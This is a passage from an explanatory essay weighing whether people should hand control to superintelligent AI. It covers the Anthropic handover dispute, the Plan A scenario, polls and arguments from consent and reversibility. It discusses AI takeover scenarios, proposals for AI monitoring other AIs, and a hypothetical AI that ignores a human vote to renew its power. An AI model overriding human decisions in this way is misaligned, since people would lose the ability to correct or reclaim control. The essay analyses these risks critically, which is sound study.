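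The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in December, dislikes every option. He agrees that handover is a bad plan, but he thinks the AI companies that disown it have nothing better. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, for example, proposes that trusted AIs monitor the others and keep dangerous ones from getting far enough ahead to do serious harm. Mowshowitz replies that this would work only with a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to impose. The only alternative that seems no worse to him than handover is not building superintelligence.

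### The quarrel over Anthropic

On November 25, Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, and that rival executives were speaking out against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that advocates of autocracy had promised greater efficiency since ancient times, and that people should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this applied word for word to rule by AI, which he distinguished from letting an AI drive a car or design a drug.

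Both accounts could be true, because a chief executive may oppose something that many of his employees favor. Critics pointed to an old internal slide, made public in a lawsuit, that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". But the phrase appeared in parentheses in a question about the company's vision, so it is weak evidence of a policy. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

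Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people working on AI safety support handover, with a higher share inside the companies. Teslo was guessing about a community she had recently joined. The rivals who spoke up for human control have a commercial interest in embarrassing Anthropic, and they are building similar machines.

### What people would get if they refused

Whether people should hand over control depends heavily on what would happen otherwise, and the two sides rarely have the same alternative in mind. Alexander fears rule by a few people. Would-be tyrants fail today, he argues, largely because they need workers and soldiers, who believe in democracy and would turn on them. AI could remove that obstacle. Requiring several officials to approve every military order would not help much, because they could conspire, and a would-be dictator would need to succeed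 only once, even if every earlier attempt had failed.

This is a strong reason to want machines that refuse to take part in a coup. It doesn't support letting them govern in other respects, since an army can be loyal to a constitution without writing the laws.

The scenario Plan A assumes something just as bleak. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026. Alexander, who wrote a little of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story begins in a world heading for either catastrophe or permanent rule by a technological oligarchy. The United States then makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would. The United States and China agree to put AI chips in registered data centers that each side can audit. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips.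 The two governments then develop AI at a moderate pace until 2040.

Readers disagree about whether Plan A ends in handover. Teslo considers it the most concrete account of handover yet written, whereas *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, a critical newsletter essay, describes its ending as one where people have gods for servants. If nobody could dismiss such a servant, it would still be a master in the sense that worried Sparrow, even if it took orders.

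Whether people should give up control depends heavily on how likely they are to die out if they keep it. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 7 points, a kept life 6, and extinction 0. If people who keep control of powerful AI have a probability *p* of dying out, keeping control is worth 7 × (1 − *p*). If a keeper they believe to be benevolent has a probability *q* of killing them instead, handover is worth 6 × (1 − *q*). At a *p* of 10 percent, keeping control is worth 6.3, which is better than even a perfectly safe keeper. At 20 percent, it is worth 5.6, and handover is better if *q* is below about 7 percent. At 50 percent, handover is better even if *q* is as high as 41 percent.

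These values are invented, but people could accept all of them and still disagree about handing over control, simply because they estimate the two risks differently. Nobody knows either risk with any precision. The calculation also leaves out Mowshowitz's option of not building superintelligence, which would avoid both risks.

Ezra Klein compares giving up control with life today. In his New York Times column of October 18, 2026, "Would You Press This Button?", he asks Americans to imagine a button that would make China by far the most powerful country in the world. Americans would get cheap energy, new medicines, drugs for their moods and perhaps a life without work. In return, they would lose control for good and would barely understand what was happening at the frontier of science. Klein then puts AI in China's place. His father is a retired mathematician who studied how electrons move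 through disordered crystals. He told Klein that he was glad to be retired for the first time, after watching OpenAI's systems solve in an afternoon two problems central to his research that had seemed out of reach.

The button is a vivid but confusing test. An American might refuse to press it because they distrust the Chinese government or because they want their own country to be first, and Alexander would say that the second motive should be discounted. Klein's better point is that control depends on understanding. Few people can follow advanced mathematics now, but he thinks a world in which nobody could would be fundamentally different.

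Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, objects that Klein poses the dilemma from the top of society. Losing one's place at the edge of human knowledge is a real loss for a mathematician like Klein's father, but most people never had such a place and already rely on others who know more. Pickett (2026), in *People Want Economic Change but Have Stopped Trusting Governments to Deliver It*, suggests how little control people feel they have. In a survey of 17 large economies, only 31 percent believed their government would act in the long-term interest of most people, and two-thirds thought the system favored the rich and powerful. Two-thirds still called democracy the best way to govern, though four in ten said a strong leader would serve their country better. People who believe the powerful have rigged the system may have little control to lose, but they may also want more, which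 a keeper could not give them.

Life under the machines compares far better with life today for the very poor. A mother whose baby may die because she lacks money has reasons to press Klein's button that his readers don't. But she needs medicine and income, and those don't obviously require handing over control. GiveDirectly's cash transfers to households in Kenya halved infant deaths without taking away anyone's vote. To show that the poor need machines in charge, a defender of the handover would have to show that people who kept control of the wealth machines produce would fail to share it. That isn't absurd, given how rich countries treat poor ones now, but it is a reason to give the poor more power over the wealth, which a handover would not do.

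### Whether people could change their minds

People often make good decisions by trying something and going back if it disappoints them. An irreversible bargain rules this out, so it has to be much better than the alternative to be worth accepting now. Even Hobbes thought the duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect his subjects. If a superintelligence failed to protect people, by Hobbes's reasoning they would no longer have to obey it, but they would still be unable to take back control.

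As a compromise, people could give an AI power for ten years and then vote on whether to renew it. This would work only if the AI honored the vote, because an AI strong enough to protect everyone from every threat would also be strong enough to ignore it. The compromise is more promising if the AI controls only some things. A country that let an AI run its tax system but kept its own police and power stations could take the tax system back.

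Waiting also does harm, because people will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons why a long delay might be impossible. One is that agreements between rivals decay. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lapsed in 2026 after a few decades, and the 2015 deal with Iran held for barely two years. A government that had hidden 1.5 percent of its own chips from inspectors might build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. As chips and methods improve, a machine that now needs a data center the size of a city might run in a university laboratory, where inspectors would never find it.

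*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that humanity could wait a thousand years for superintelligence and still have billions of galaxies to settle. Most of the dangers in the meantime are human-made, and a civilization able to agree on a lasting pause could probably manage those too.

The two disagree mainly about how long such agreements can hold. Plan A selects examples that make agreements look fragile. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But AI gets cheaper to build every year, far more than nuclear weapons do, so a pause of a thousand years seems very implausible. A few decades would be enough to learn a lot about whether people can trust a keeper.

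Many people may give up control gradually, without ever making a single decision to do so. Klein thinks the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is both more likely than a sudden machine revolt and harder to avoid. His most ordinary example is Muse, an assistant from Meta that had led Apple's app charts for weeks. Its underlying model is fairly simple, but it is useful because people give it access to their email, calendars and bank accounts and let it act for them. Each of these permissions is easy to withdraw, but withdrawing them all may be much harder once everyone in a society depends on them.

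### Who may agree for people not yet born

Rousseau thought that a free vote by everyone alive to give up control permanently could not bind their children. He wrote that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because they are born free and only they have the right to dispose of their liberty.

A defender of handing over control can reply that nobody chooses the world they are born into. Children inherit constitutions, debts and a climate they never agreed to. Refusing the handover would also be a decision made without their consent, and it might lead to more disease or to human extinction.

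The reply works against anyone who believes that consent is always necessary. It is less effective against Rousseau, because most of what children inherit is open to change. In a letter of 1789, Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law should expire after about nineteen years so that no generation could rule the next. Countries have managed without his rule because later generations can repeal laws and amend constitutions. A permanent handover of control would take away that power, and only a grave danger that those generations would otherwise face could justify it. The argument from consent therefore depends on the size of the danger, and it is decisive against a permanent handover made merely for comfort.

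People alive today have not consented either. Plan A rests on an agreement between two governments, although everyone on earth would live with the result. Amodei's insistence on legitimate democratic processes addresses this in principle, but no electorate has yet voted on whether companies should build superintelligence. Individuals can already let an AI make their own decisions for as long as they like, but that doesn't give them the right to make this choice for other people.

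### Whether the comfort would last

The Greeks in Rousseau's example were safe in the Cyclops's cave only until he wanted to eat them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives the best argument that people under superintelligent machines would not be in that position. It points out that farm animals suffer because people want something from them. Advanced AIs would want nothing from people, so they would have no reason to exploit them, and keeping people comfortable would take a tiny fraction of the available resources. Even slight goodwill, which AIs might pick up from training on human writing, would then be enough for them to do it. Similarly, people would probably save a civilization of intelligent octopuses from dying out if they could do so easily and safely.

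On this account, people would live about as well as anyone could on a small share of the universe's matter. They would lose the chance to get more, and with it the chance to grow into minds as powerful as the ones in charge. Someone who hopes for a long and pleasant human life may not feel this as a loss. The essay predicts that superintelligence will govern in any case, and argues that this need not make people's decisions any less their own, since the laws of physics also govern everything people do without coercing them. But a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, would have preferences about what people do.

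Readers of the essay doubted that the arrangement would be stable. One called it a very fragile balance. If the AIs cared about people slightly less, people would die out, and if they cared slightly more, they would share power. Another recalled Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison between a billionaire and machines that had enclosed the sun to capture its energy. Letting through enough light to keep the earth alive would take about the same share of the machines' resources as a couple of dollars would of a billionaire's, but billionaires don't hand everyone a couple of dollars. The essay's author answered that humanity as a whole is a much more conspicuous cause than any one stranger, and that the AIs could easily spare the resources to preserve it. Another reader added that people do spend something on saving endangered species and that a similar share of the AIs' resources would be enough to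 keep humanity alive, but many of those species are still disappearing despite the spending.

Even if the AIs began with goodwill toward people, it might not last. The essay assumes that the AIs could stop their own values from drifting. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that no single agent could hold the world under one stable set of values, or even stay coherent within a smaller territory, and cites the failure of the best alignment researchers to show how one could. If this is right, nobody can promise people lasting security under a keeper, because the keeper might be very different a century later. People would also be less certain to remain under its control, but if they had forgotten how to run things, they might not be the ones to benefit when it fell apart.

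Control doesn't guarantee security either. Free countries have started disastrous wars and voted for governments that ruined them, but their citizens usually have some way to end their own suffering. Without control, people's safety depends entirely on whether the keeper starts with good motives and never loses them, and Hobbes's reason for expecting good treatment no longer applies.

### What people say they would choose

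In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, described a dozen possible futures and deliberately left open which was best. Five of them show how widely control can vary.

| Scenario | How people live | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | Safe and rich, in regions with different ways of life that they can move between | An AI that everyone knows about |
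| Protector god | Happily, feeling that they run their own affairs | An AI that hides and intervenes discreetly |
| Zookeeper | Alive, but treated like zoo animals and unhappy about it | An AI that keeps some people around |
| Enslaved god | Well or badly, depending on who controls the AI | The people who have confined it |
| Gatekeeper | Largely as they choose | People, except that an AI stops anyone from building a rival |

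The benevolent dictator most resembles the pampered prisoner's keeper, although its subjects can at least choose a different region. The protector god poses a harder problem, because people who don't know they have a keeper can't object to it. Tegmark invited readers to say online which future they preferred. People who read a popular book about AI and then look for a survey on it aren't typical, so their answers are a poor guide to what the public wants.

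Blue Rose Research conducted the most direct poll of ordinary Americans, and Teslo published the results in November in *Building an unpopular world* (2026). Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* report other polls about related fears. The questions in the table are paraphrases.

| Pollster | People asked | Question | Answer |
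|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | Just over 2,000 US adults | A world without work | 65% against, 20% in favor, 15% unsure |
| Blue Rose Research | Same | Humans making all major decisions | 68% in favor |
| Blue Rose Research | Same | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% against |
| Blue Rose Research | Same | Pressing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | US adults | Risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% call it high |
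| Fox News | 1,004 registered voters | AI eventually taking control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned |

Teslo concludes that most Americans reject the future that AI's builders regard as success, and that the builders are therefore asking people to accept perhaps a one-in-ten chance of extinction for something most of them don't want. The majorities are so large that, for now, it looks very unlikely that the public will demand a handover of control. But Teslo opposes handover, and her paraphrases of the survey questions don't show what respondents were told about the benefits. People who reject "a world without work" may be imagining unemployment as they know it, with its shame and unpaid bills.

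The wording of the question matters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most preferred to slow it down, partly because they thought the country had to compete with China. Two months later, 58 percent of Blue Rose's sample would press a button to stop it. Opinion may have hardened in between, but it is at least as likely that many people choose to slow AI down when a poll offers that option, and choose to stop it when the only alternative is to let it advance.

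As reported, none of these polls included a question about how much safety or wealth people would want in return for control. All of the polls were of Americans, most of whom have enough to eat. De Brigard's students tended to prefer whatever life they imagined they already had, and Americans who reject a world run by machines may be doing the same. People in a Kenyan village might answer differently, and so might people in a society who had grown up with a keeper.

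Some of the Americans who tell pollsters they want humans to make all the major decisions have presumably also given Muse their bank passwords. This need not be inconsistent, since paying a bill is a minor decision and they can delete the app at any time.
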